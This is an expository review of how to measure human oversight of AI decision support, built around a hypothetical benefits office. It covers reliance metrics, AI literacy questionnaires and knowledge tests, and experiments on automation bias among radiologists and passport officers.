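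Software can shift the threshold without anybody noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a given theme, so the signal was the theme rather than an AI error. People who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to answer yes than people who worked without AI, although overall accuracy didn't differ measurably. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the shift, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They recruited members of the public online, and knowing more about word puzzles isn't equivalent to having ten years of experience deciding claims.

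The calculation assumes that the evidence for right and wrong marks follows bell curves of equal width, which the office can't check from one pair of rates. It also fails when a rate is 0 or 1. If a caseworker rejects all eight wrong marks in a short test, for example, R is 1 and z(R) is infinite, so analysts have to adjust R before using it.

Unfair marks are harder to deal with than inaccurate ones. Langer and colleagues want the theory to cover both, but they point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the software marks seasonal workers as suspect twice as often as other claimants, and they do misreport their income twice as often. Until the city decides whether marking them more often is unfair, nobody can say whether a caseworker who accepts such a mark has missed an unfair one.

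### What the caseworker would have decided alone

Some of the 40 wrong marks that Vera accepted may match mistakes she would have made without the AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) identifies such mistakes by having people decide each case twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice.

They then calculate two shares, using only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

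Vera's 1,000 claims could have gone like this:

| Her first answer | The mark | Claims | After seeing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 800 | she keeps her answer on all 800 |
| wrong | right | 100 | she switches on 73 |
| right | wrong | 65 | she keeps her answer on 60 |
| wrong | wrong | 35 | she keeps her answer on all 35 |

Her relative AI reliance is 73% (73 of 100), and her relative self-reliance is 92% (60 of 65). Of the 40 wrong marks she accepted, the software misled her on only five, and she made the same mistake by herself on the other 35. Her detection rate of 60% doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

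The table also shows that she gets 865 claims right without the software, or 86.5%. With it she gets 93.3% right, which is better than either could do alone. Schemmer and colleagues require this for reliance to be appropriate when the goal is performance. By that definition, the pair of scores a person needs depends on the task and on how accurate she and the AI are.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real jobs people never make an independent decision before they see the AI's output, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The extra step can also improve people's performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which having to decide first reduced overreliance. So if the city tests Vera in two steps but shows her the mark straight away in her daily work, the test may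 overstate how well she does that work. To avoid this, the city could give her the same claims without marks some weeks earlier, though this would take more of her time and she might remember them.

Other studies use simpler measures of how far people follow advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of people's initial disagreements with the AI that ended with them switching to its answer. Vera switched in 78 of 165, or 47%. For numerical advice, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. If a caseworker first puts a family's entitlement at €400, the software calculates €600 and she settles on €550, she has moved three quarters of the way to the software's figure, a weight of 0.75. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

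### How far she falls short of an ideal decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. They describe experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the AI too little. Yet most of the mistakes researchers counted were cases where people had accepted wrong advice, which the researchers called overreliance.

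Their alternative is to compare the person with a benchmark, the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses whichever answer is likely to give the better result. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. For Vera, the baseline is the software's 90%. The benchmark can't be higher than 96.5%, because she and the software were both wrong on 35 claims. At 93.3%, she has covered about half the distance from the baseline to that limit.

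Guo and colleagues divide the remaining gap into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Vera and the software disagreed on 165 claims, and she went with the software on 78 of them. The ideal decision-maker would have done so on 100. If limited to 78, it would have chosen only claims on which the software was right and scored 94.3%. So of Vera's 3.2-point gap, 2.2 points are reliance loss and 1.0 is discrimination loss. Measured this way, she relies on the software too little, even though she accepted 40 wrong marks.

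The result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. The 96.5% figure holds only if the file always contains enough information to settle who is right, and in many real claims it won't. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate, in which the ideal decision-maker groups similar cases and follows one rule for each group. With a lower benchmark, Vera would be closer to the best she could achieve, and the split between the two losses could change.

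Their method measures losses in payoffs, so the city could set a larger loss for a wrongful hold than for a wrongful payment. It also assigns only a small loss to a wrong choice between two answers that were about equally likely to be right, whereas a simple count of mistakes weights every wrong choice equally.

When Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyze three published experiments, some of the results looked different. In an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the AI's own accuracy, so participants could add almost nothing, however well they used its advice.

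The hotel review result suggests that before the city blames or trains anyone, it should check how often its caseworkers are right on the claims that the software gets wrong. If they hardly ever are, they can't act as a safeguard, and judging better when to rely on the software won't change that. They would need more information about the claims or better knowledge of the rules.

### Researchers use three definitions of appropriate reliance

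Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies use the traditional view, which considers only the AI's advice and the final decision. Another ten use the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers the person's first answer. The remaining two use what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which considers whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

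The views differ on how to classify the 35 claims on which Vera and the software were both wrong. These claims count as overreliance in the traditional view and as a separate category, "detrimental reliance", in the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude them. Vera's score depends heavily on the formula. She accepted 40% of the wrong marks. If the office counts only claims on which she was right at first and the mark was wrong, she accepted the mark on 5 out of 65, or 8%. The formula for overreliance in the review's appendix divides the same five claims by all 165 initial disagreements, which gives 3%. A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures as Vera's rate of overreliance, so a figure without its formula is of little use in an impact assessment.

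The studies also provide little evidence about professionals. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly people recruited online, and in nearly half the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most measured reliance in a single session, and the review found little work on how reliance changes over time. The formulas don't depend on who took part, but a typical score from these experiments is a poor guide to what the city should expect from a caseworker who has decided rent claims for years and will use the same software every day.

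### Why testing people differs from testing software

The city could run its software on the same 1,000 old claims every night, and every copy of the program, in every district, would give each claim the same mark each time. Vera checks sixty claims a day, so she would need more than three weeks to get through them once. A second test would need new claims because she might remember some from the first. Only about six of each day's sixty marks would be wrong, so a short test would also measure her detection rate much less precisely than her acceptance rate.

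The caseworker's use of the software would change during those three weeks. In research at Google DeepMind by Jain and colleagues, people who checked facts with an AI assistant got better with practice. After that, an assistant that only showed them search results and evidence no longer helped, and versions that pushed them more strongly towards an answer made them less accurate. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, some groups who saw AI recommendations had lowered their thresholds by the second half of just 20 trials. A test in a caseworker's first week therefore measures someone who is still learning to use the software.

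People also get tired, and Gaube and colleagues list lapses of attention and motivation among the reasons people miss signs of an error. A half-hour test on a Tuesday morning will probably reflect how well an operator works at that time better than how well they handle the last ten claims on a Friday.

Caseworkers differ from one another much more than copies of a program do. Two of the three caseworkers, Nora, Ines and Vera, improve on the software, and nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from one person's threshold, which should be fairly easy to correct. But their average joint accuracy is 89.3%, slightly below the software's, so the city might wrongly conclude from the average alone that human review does no good.

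Unlike the software, a caseworker usually knows when someone is testing her. This may not make her more careful, because the evidence on pressure is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more often. Participants who took longer to decide were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but worse at accepting right advice when their own answer was wrong. A test that gives Vera more time than she usually has at work could therefore raise her detection rate and lower her acceptance rate.

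Finally, an operator's result can go out of date even if she hasn't changed. Suppose the supplier improves the software from 90% to 95% accuracy. If Nora's two rates stay the same, her joint accuracy is now 94.1%, so she slightly lowers the software's accuracy where she used to slightly raise it. Vera may not recognise the new version's mistakes yet. If her detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, her joint accuracy is 93.15%, a little lower than before the update and almost two points below the software alone. Retesting only the software would show a five-point improvement and miss these effects.

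## Questionnaires and knowledge tests

Vera would need more than three weeks to decide 1,000 test claims, but she could fill in a questionnaire about AI during a coffee break, and the city could send it to every caseworker at almost no cost. Questionnaires and short knowledge tests therefore appeal to anyone who has to write about operators in an impact assessment. Most measure general AI literacy, and some cover trust in AI, habits of checking it or ways of relying on it.

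### Rating one's own ability

On a self-rating scale, people indicate how well a statement describes them. *MAILS* (2023) introduced the Meta AI Literacy Scale. Researchers wrote 60 statements about AI literacy and 12 about related psychological abilities, then tested them on 300 German-speaking adults. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) offer a short version with ten statements. People give a number from 0 to 10 for each statement, such as "I can assess what advantages and disadvantages the use of an artificial intelligence entails."

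A measurement is reliable if it is consistent. For a caseworker who picks 8 on a rating scale, this means that she would pick about the same number next week and that her answers to similar statements agree. Researchers often report the agreement between answers as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and they usually accept values above 0.7. A conclusion drawn from the score is valid if the evidence supports it. Even if the caseworker picks 8 every time, the city would still need evidence before concluding that she can judge an AI system well.

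Self-ratings can make training look very successful. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot programme on thinking critically with AI, after which 14 participants rated themselves higher on eight of nine MAILS dimensions. Their average rating for understanding AI rose from 34 to 52 out of 60. These ratings don't show whether participants had learned a great deal or felt more confident because they had just taken part in a programme on the subject.

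### Questions with a right answer

A knowledge test doesn't depend on how people rate themselves. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and the student chooses the next step: accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check the original paper, or get a second summary from another AI. The best answer is evidently to check the paper, and about 72% of the 200 students in a pilot got the question right.

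The final test had an alpha of 0.80 among 355 students in higher education, and it was most precise for people with slightly below-average knowledge. Jin and colleagues then examined whether scores predicted anything outside the test. They gave 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds charts on how two nurses worked during a simulated shift. The students answered questions about the charts without a chatbot, then did the same task with new data and a chatbot.

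Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their results without help and their skill at reading charts. The effect was modest. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test scored, on average, 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task, which would move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Skill at reading charts mattered somewhat more, at 0.32. For the benefits office, this suggests that knowing the rules on income may matter at least as much as knowing about AI.

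The experiment is useful evidence because the students did real work with an AI. But Jin and colleagues had built the chatbot to make few errors, and they measured how well the students answered the questions, not how often the students caught the chatbot giving wrong information. The result is therefore of little use for predicting whether a caseworker with a high GLAT score would have a high detection rate.

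Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed a longer test, AICOS, for adults in general. They gave 107 questions to 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51 of the questions, which take about 22 minutes to answer. Some are as simple as "What is a 'prompt'?", while others describe a situation. AICOS scores had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on questions from two older AI tests, and 0.42 with scores on a five-question quiz that required technical knowledge, especially of computing. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

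AICOS scores predict how people do on another knowledge test, but nobody in the study made a decision with an AI's help. Markus and colleagues warn that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour.

People in computing and data science averaged 31.7 out of 51 on the test, and people in social affairs and education averaged 27.2. A new IT trainee who has never read a benefit rule could easily outscore an experienced caseworker. Given an alpha of 0.83 and the spread of scores in this sample, one person's score also has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is more than the gap between those two groups.

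Markus and colleagues have since published a 12-question version, AICOS-S. Verí (2026) reports in *Beyond AI Literacy* that it comes with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, so a city can compare its staff with the general population. The median score is 8, and the cut-offs for low and high scores are 4 and 11, roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. These cut-offs are based on how common each score is, not on how many mistakes people with that score make at work.

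### How closely self-ratings match test scores

Verí's review examined how well self-ratings agree with tests. If the two agreed well, the city could skip the tests. The review covers 24 empirical publications and updates a 2024 review, which had found 13 self-rating scales for AI literacy but only three performance tests.

Verí sorts what the instruments measure into four domains. The first is knowledge and use, which includes knowing what a prompt is. "Epistemic oversight" is checking whether an AI's claims are true and well supported. "Reliance calibration" covers how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI, and "operational control" covers how they supervise AI that carries out actions. Someone can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, or check its claims carefully without knowing how it works. Verí therefore argues against treating the domains as stages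 of a single progression.

Verí combined three studies that had measured both self-ratings and test scores in the same people. The correlation between the two was 0.21 among 120 adults in the study by Koch and colleagues, 0.04 among 514 people in the AICOS study, and 0.05 among 2,131 in the AICOS-S study. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156.

A correlation of 0.055 is close to useless for choosing people. If the city picked the half of its staff who rated themselves highest, about 52% of them would also be in the top half on the test, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. Picking staff at random would give 50%. At the upper end of the interval, the 52% would rise only to 55%.

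The pooled estimate is much weaker evidence than one would expect from 2,765 participants. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of MAILS for the self-ratings, so the result may not hold for other questionnaires. The largest study, which accounts for 77% of the weight, also reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 11% of the time. With 2,131 people, the p-value should be about 0.02. The discrepancy is unexplained. Perhaps fewer people completed both measures, or one of the numbers is wrong.

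Verí kept the study in and disclosed the problem. Without it, the pooled correlation is 0.107, with an interval from −0.747 to 0.828, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations. The evidence gives the city no reason to replace a test with self-ratings, but it can't establish how weak the relationship is in general.

A likely reason for the low figures is that the two instruments measure different things. People rate their ability to weigh up advantages and disadvantages, and then answer questions about specific facts. Random measurement error doesn't explain the figures, because correcting for it in both measures would raise the correlation in the AICOS study only from 0.04 to about 0.05. Markus and colleagues counted the low correlation in their test's favour, because earlier research had found that what people know is often barely related to what they think they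 know.

Verí also discusses a study of 288 teachers by Zhang and colleagues, in which the 12 correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated their AI literacy, some underestimated it and others were about right. If the city chose people for training by their self-ratings, it could send a modest expert on a beginners' course and leave out a confident colleague who needs it.

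These studies compare people's knowledge with their opinion of it. The city has more reason to care whether caseworkers can judge their own performance when they use AI. The experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its 83 students also rated their own skill with ChatGPT, and those ratings did not predict how well they did with the chatbot. Students who rated themselves higher did slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance.

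But the students rated their skill in general. Asking them how many of the chart questions they had just got right would have tested their self-knowledge more directly. Vera misses 40 of every 100 wrong marks. If she believes she misses five, she has little reason to read the files more carefully, and the office can correct that belief only if it has measured her detection rate.

### Trust, dependence and reliance

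Trust questionnaires contain plain statements such as "I trust artificial intelligence", which comes from an attitude scale that Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) used in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. Verí describes S-TIAS, a three-statement scale. Scores on it changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

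Whether a high trust score is good or bad depends on how much trust the software deserves. The city might learn more by asking caseworkers both before and after an update. If the update made the marks on seasonal workers much less accurate but caseworkers trusted the marks as much as before, the caseworkers might not have noticed the change.

Other scales measure dependence. Lau and colleagues also used one that includes the statement "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI". If many caseworkers agreed with a version of this statement about the benefits software, the city would have good reason to test how well they perform without it.

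Hou and colleagues developed a questionnaire that students fill in after solving a problem with AI, to assess how they relied on it. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. A similar item for the benefits office might read "I accepted the mark without opening the file". Answers about a task that people have just finished are probably more informative than general opinions about AI. But people who use AI thoughtlessly may not notice that they do, and the answers don't show whether the advice people accepted was right.

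### Comparing a questionnaire with real fact-checking

Lau and colleagues developed a 13-statement self-rating scale in six studies with 1,341 participants. Unlike most developers of such scales, they compared people's answers with what they did. The statements cover verification ("I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it"), motivation to understand AI ("I try to understand why the AI makes certain recommendations") and reflection on its effects ("I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment").

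When people retook the questionnaire, their two total scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. This moderate reliability may be enough to compare groups, but an individual's score can shift noticeably in two weeks.

Lau and colleagues first compared scores with performance on a short reasoning test with trick questions, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and "all but 8 died". They predicted that people with higher scores would do better, but found no reliable relationship. Their explanation is that this kind of test mostly measures numeracy and whether people have seen the questions before.

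The researchers then designed a task closer to the questionnaire's subject. A chatbot showed 191 adults 12 statements, six of them false, and participants judged each one correct or incorrect or said they were unsure. Half the statements came with a link to a page with relevant evidence. The others had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. The researchers varied at random which statement got which link. People with higher scores on the questionnaire judged the statements more accurately. They also reported checking more often and in more ways.

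This is better evidence than a comparison with another questionnaire, but the task differs from the caseworker's job. Half of the statements were false, whereas only one in ten of the city's marks is wrong. Lau and colleagues also measured performance as the share of all 12 statements answered correctly. Like joint accuracy, this measure doesn't give separate acceptance and detection rates.

Ines would probably agree strongly that she often checks what the software tells her, yet she rejects so many correct marks that she makes the office's decisions less accurate. A high score for verification therefore does not necessarily mean that an operator makes good decisions.

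The total score can also hide differences in verification, the part that matters most in the office, because it averages the three parts with equal weight. Suppose one caseworker scores 5 out of 5 for verification, 3 for motivation and 2 for reflection, while another scores 2, 4 and 4. Both get a total score of 3.3, although only the first says she regularly checks the AI's output.

### Putting the questions in a job

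Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, used an existing general AI literacy test as a starting point while training people for robotics work in the US Navy, and found that some of its questions were out of date. One assumed that people could recognise an AI because it didn't understand irony, and another that humans were better at proving mathematical theorems. GLAT has a similar problem with a question on whether a language model can accurately summarise the latest market trends, since many chatbots can now look them up.

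Bogart and colleagues replaced many of the questions and gave the revised test to 13 trainees before and after the course. Scores did not measurably improve overall, and they fell on questions about data, perhaps because the course had trainees practise with data but didn't emphasise the terminology. The trainees did much better on short quizzes about what the course had taught, so an employer who looked only at the general test might have cancelled a course that was working.

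The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions set in naval situations, originally for a competition at the end of the course. In one, an AI model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, but many of the engineers' reports that are supposed to confirm the failures contain only the words "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that the model may have difficulty learning useful patterns from such inconsistent labels. A version for the benefits office could describe old case files in which the reason for holding a claim is often recorded only as "other".

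The table compares how well the two tests predicted results on three other competition tasks.

| Competition task | Correlation with the general test | Correlation with the job scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choosing and labelling images to train a robot's recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

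The scenarios did better on two tasks and worse on the third. (These figures conflict with the paper's text, according to which the general test was the better predictor for written explanations.) Only ten people had results on every measure, so a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The study also did not establish why the scenarios might work better. The reason could be their naval setting, or that they required people to apply knowledge rather than remember it.

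The study supports trying job scenarios, but it doesn't prove that they work. A scenario question is also easier than the same task in the office, because it tells the trainee that the reports are vague, while a caseworker has to notice this herself among sixty claims a day.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions, such as searching records, changing files and sending messages. Suppose the city replaced its software with an agent that requests payslips from employers, recalculates each family's entitlement and drafts the letters. The caseworker would have to decide which records the agent may change, notice when a new payslip makes its plan wrong, and choose whether to let it continue, undo some of its work or start again. When the agent reported that it had contacted an employer, she would also have to check that it had.

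Verí found no validated instrument that tests this combination of abilities in an individual. A few instruments cover parts of it, and the Navy scenarios come fairly close to real work, but questionnaires and tests such as MAILS, GLAT and AICOS don't cover it at all. This finding is based on 24 publications from a search that ended in August 2026 and was not meant to be exhaustive, so Verí may have missed an instrument, or somebody may have published one since.

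Verí proposes to fill the gap with four assessments: a knowledge test, a measure of how people check AI's claims, a measure of reliance, and a realistic task with an agent. People would have to pass each one. For example, a caseworker who gave the agent permission to change payment records when it only needed to read them could not make up for this with a high score on the knowledge test.

This rule makes sense for mistakes that could do serious harm, but nobody has tested the full set, and Verí offers it as a design that still needs validation. Until someone validates it, the city can't use a literacy score as evidence that a caseworker is ready to supervise an agent.

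### Claims that a score can support

Suppose the city's impact assessment concludes that its caseworkers are competent to review the software's marks because their median score on AICOS-S was 9 out of 12. That is slightly above the median for German-speaking adults. The score is fair evidence of baseline knowledge, provided the norms suit the city's staff, but it doesn't show that they are competent to review the marks.

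Low scores can support a claim that staff need training, so they also help with the legal duty to support AI literacy. But AICOS-S can't identify which topic staff need training in. Verí reports that the test's scores for separate subjects are too unreliable to interpret. A short quiz on the known limitations of the city's own software would be more useful for this.

The city can also evaluate a course by giving a knowledge test before and after it, if the questions match what the course teaches. Self-ratings can support claims about a caseworker's confidence, which may affect whether she acts on her judgement.

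None of these scores can establish that someone is fit to decide real cases. The studies of GLAT, AICOS and the scale by Lau and colleagues did not compare scores with the acceptance and detection rates of people who make such decisions for a living, so there is no basis for a pass mark. The city could look for a basis by comparing its caseworkers' scores with their results on test claims. With only 40 caseworkers, however, the correlation would be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the city would probably have to pool its data with other offices.

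A pass mark on a self-rating scale would also give people a reason to overrate themselves. A caseworker whose job depended on the result, for example, might report that she always checks the sources even if she doesn't. Lau and colleagues found no relationship between people's scores and their tendency to present themselves favourably, but their participants were filling in an online survey and had nothing to gain from a high score.

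## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can observe what people decide instead of asking them what they usually do. They give people cases with known answers, show them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how many final decisions are right. Someone writing an impact assessment would want the results to show which people use AI well and whether training helps.

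### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the city runs such an experiment with 60 caseworkers. It first collects old rent claims and establishes the right answer to each, perhaps by having two senior officers assess every file independently. Medical researchers can often determine the correct reading of a mammogram from later evidence, such as a biopsy or three years without a tumour.

Next, the city chooses the marks that caseworkers will see. It could use the software's own marks, but then only about ten of 100 claims would have a wrong mark. It could also plant wrong marks, but they must be plausible, because catching an absurd mark proves very little about a caseworker. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a real face recognition system, which judged all 78 pairs of photographs correctly. The researchers reversed its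 answer on six pairs where its score was close to the borderline, so the planted errors resembled mistakes that such a system might make.

The city then randomly assigns thirty caseworkers to decide the claims with the marks and thirty to decide them without. If caseworkers could choose their group, the quicker or more confident ones might all pick the same one, and the city couldn't separate their effect on the results from the software's. Alternatively, every caseworker could decide some claims with marks and others without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but the city would have to vary the order because people may improve or tire as they go along.

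Finally, the city compares the accuracy of the caseworkers alone, the software alone, and the two together. Suppose the caseworkers get 80% of claims right alone and 87% with the marks, while the software alone gets 90%. The supplier could truthfully say that its product raised the caseworkers' accuracy by seven points, and a critic could respond that the caseworkers lowered the software's accuracy by three. The city needs all three results to check both statements.

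### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Neither the type of participant nor explanations of the AI's advice made a measurable difference.

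The results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. The more useful finding is that reviewers usually reduce accuracy when the software is more accurate than they are alone. The city's software is 90% accurate, and Vera, the best of the three caseworkers, gets 86.5% of claims right by herself. The city would therefore need evidence that its own reviewers are an exception, as Vera is.

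In a more recent experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 participants looked at two faces for two, five or ten seconds, decided whether they belonged to the same person, then saw an AI system's answer and decided again. The researchers had told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers made participants more accurate, especially when they had seen the faces only briefly, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their second answers were less accurate than their first.

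*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned physicians to work on written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for physicians with AI over the AI alone, according to the trade publication Medical Economics.

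These experiments may not have given participants a fair chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback.

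Without feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With feedback, they scored 0.12 above, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice, with scores of 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can help people recognise unreliable advice only if they sometimes find out that the advice was wrong. But none of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

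Many offices resemble the experiments in which participants got no feedback. If a caseworker pays a claim and never hears about it again, she can't learn whether she was right to accept the AI's mark.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Employers who have to name competent reviewers will probably think first of their most experienced staff. Evidence from 2023 suggested that experience gives some, but not complete, protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

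| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study had no comparison with unaided reading, so it is unknown how many they would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

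In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared how well readers detected cancer with and without a commercial AI, using errors the AI had really made. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then read the same cases with the AI six weeks later. The AI was wrong on 28 of the cases, including 14 cancers it missed. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

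The AI also wrongly flagged 14 cases without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, compared with 21% in the unaided round. The wrong prompts are very unlikely to have caused this improvement. The readers may have been generally less inclined to suspect cancer in the second round, which would also explain some of the cancers they missed. The unaided round always came first, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

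Eye-tracking suggests that the AI played a part. On the missed cancers, readers rested their eyes on slightly fewer points per second with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports no such change when the AI was right. The researchers also acknowledged that the readers had years of experience with mammograms but little experience of reading them with AI.

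In the benefits office, a "sound" mark, like an AI result with no flags, gives the caseworker no particular place to look. Her detection rate could therefore be much lower for wrong "sound" marks than for wrong "suspect" ones.

Some people who seem to resist misleading AI advice may simply know the job well. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did far better with misleading AI output than early-stage trainees, whose accuracy on malignant cases it nearly halved. But even with correct output, the early-stage trainees put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category, so many of them couldn't do the task with good advice either.

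### Why years of experience failed to predict who benefits

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with less reassuring results. In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 conditions, with AI predictions for some readings and without them for others. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true probability. With AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3.

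Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict how much each radiologist would benefit. The half they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the half they expected to gain less improved by 0.09. If they had instead divided the radiologists by their actual results, the better half would have gained 0.47 points and the other half would have lost 0.36. The radiologists did differ in how much they benefited, but these three characteristics didn't predict the differences.

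Skill without the AI was no better as a predictor of benefit from it. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, the AI seemed to help less skilled readers most, but this relationship disappeared when they used a separate set of X-rays for each measure. The same error could occur in a test of caseworkers. Suppose a caseworker has a bad morning and decides 30 test claims poorly without the software. When she decides the same claims with it on a normal day, she will probably do better even if the software doesn't help, so it will seem to help weak caseworkers most. Any office that measures both skill and benefit should use separate cases for each.

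What did matter was the AI. The larger its error on a case, the less the radiologists gained from it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues measured how people handled wrong suggestions, whereas the average benefit in Yu's study also depends on how people handled right ones. Experienced people may reject more advice of both kinds, and the effects could cancel out.

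*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining a precancerous condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts more often corrected a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, likewise found several studies in which less experienced readers of scans gained more from AI, though many of its experience groups had only one reader.

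Novices may therefore benefit most from the city's software but also be hurt most by its errors. The city can't tell from seniority alone which caseworkers have better acceptance and detection rates.

### Passport officers with long service and specialists with training

Radiologists train for years, but many officials who check a system's output learned to do so on the job. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) is still a strong reason not to assume that they get good at it. The study tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, which uses software to search for people who already hold a passport under another name. The software shows the officer the eight most similar faces in the database, and the officer decides whether one of them is the applicant.

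The researchers recreated this task with real passport photographs. Each person judged 180 lists, half of which contained the applicant, and had 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Average time at the passport office | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | none | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as one of many duties | 24 | 8.2 years | 48.1% |
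| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 years | 69.1% |

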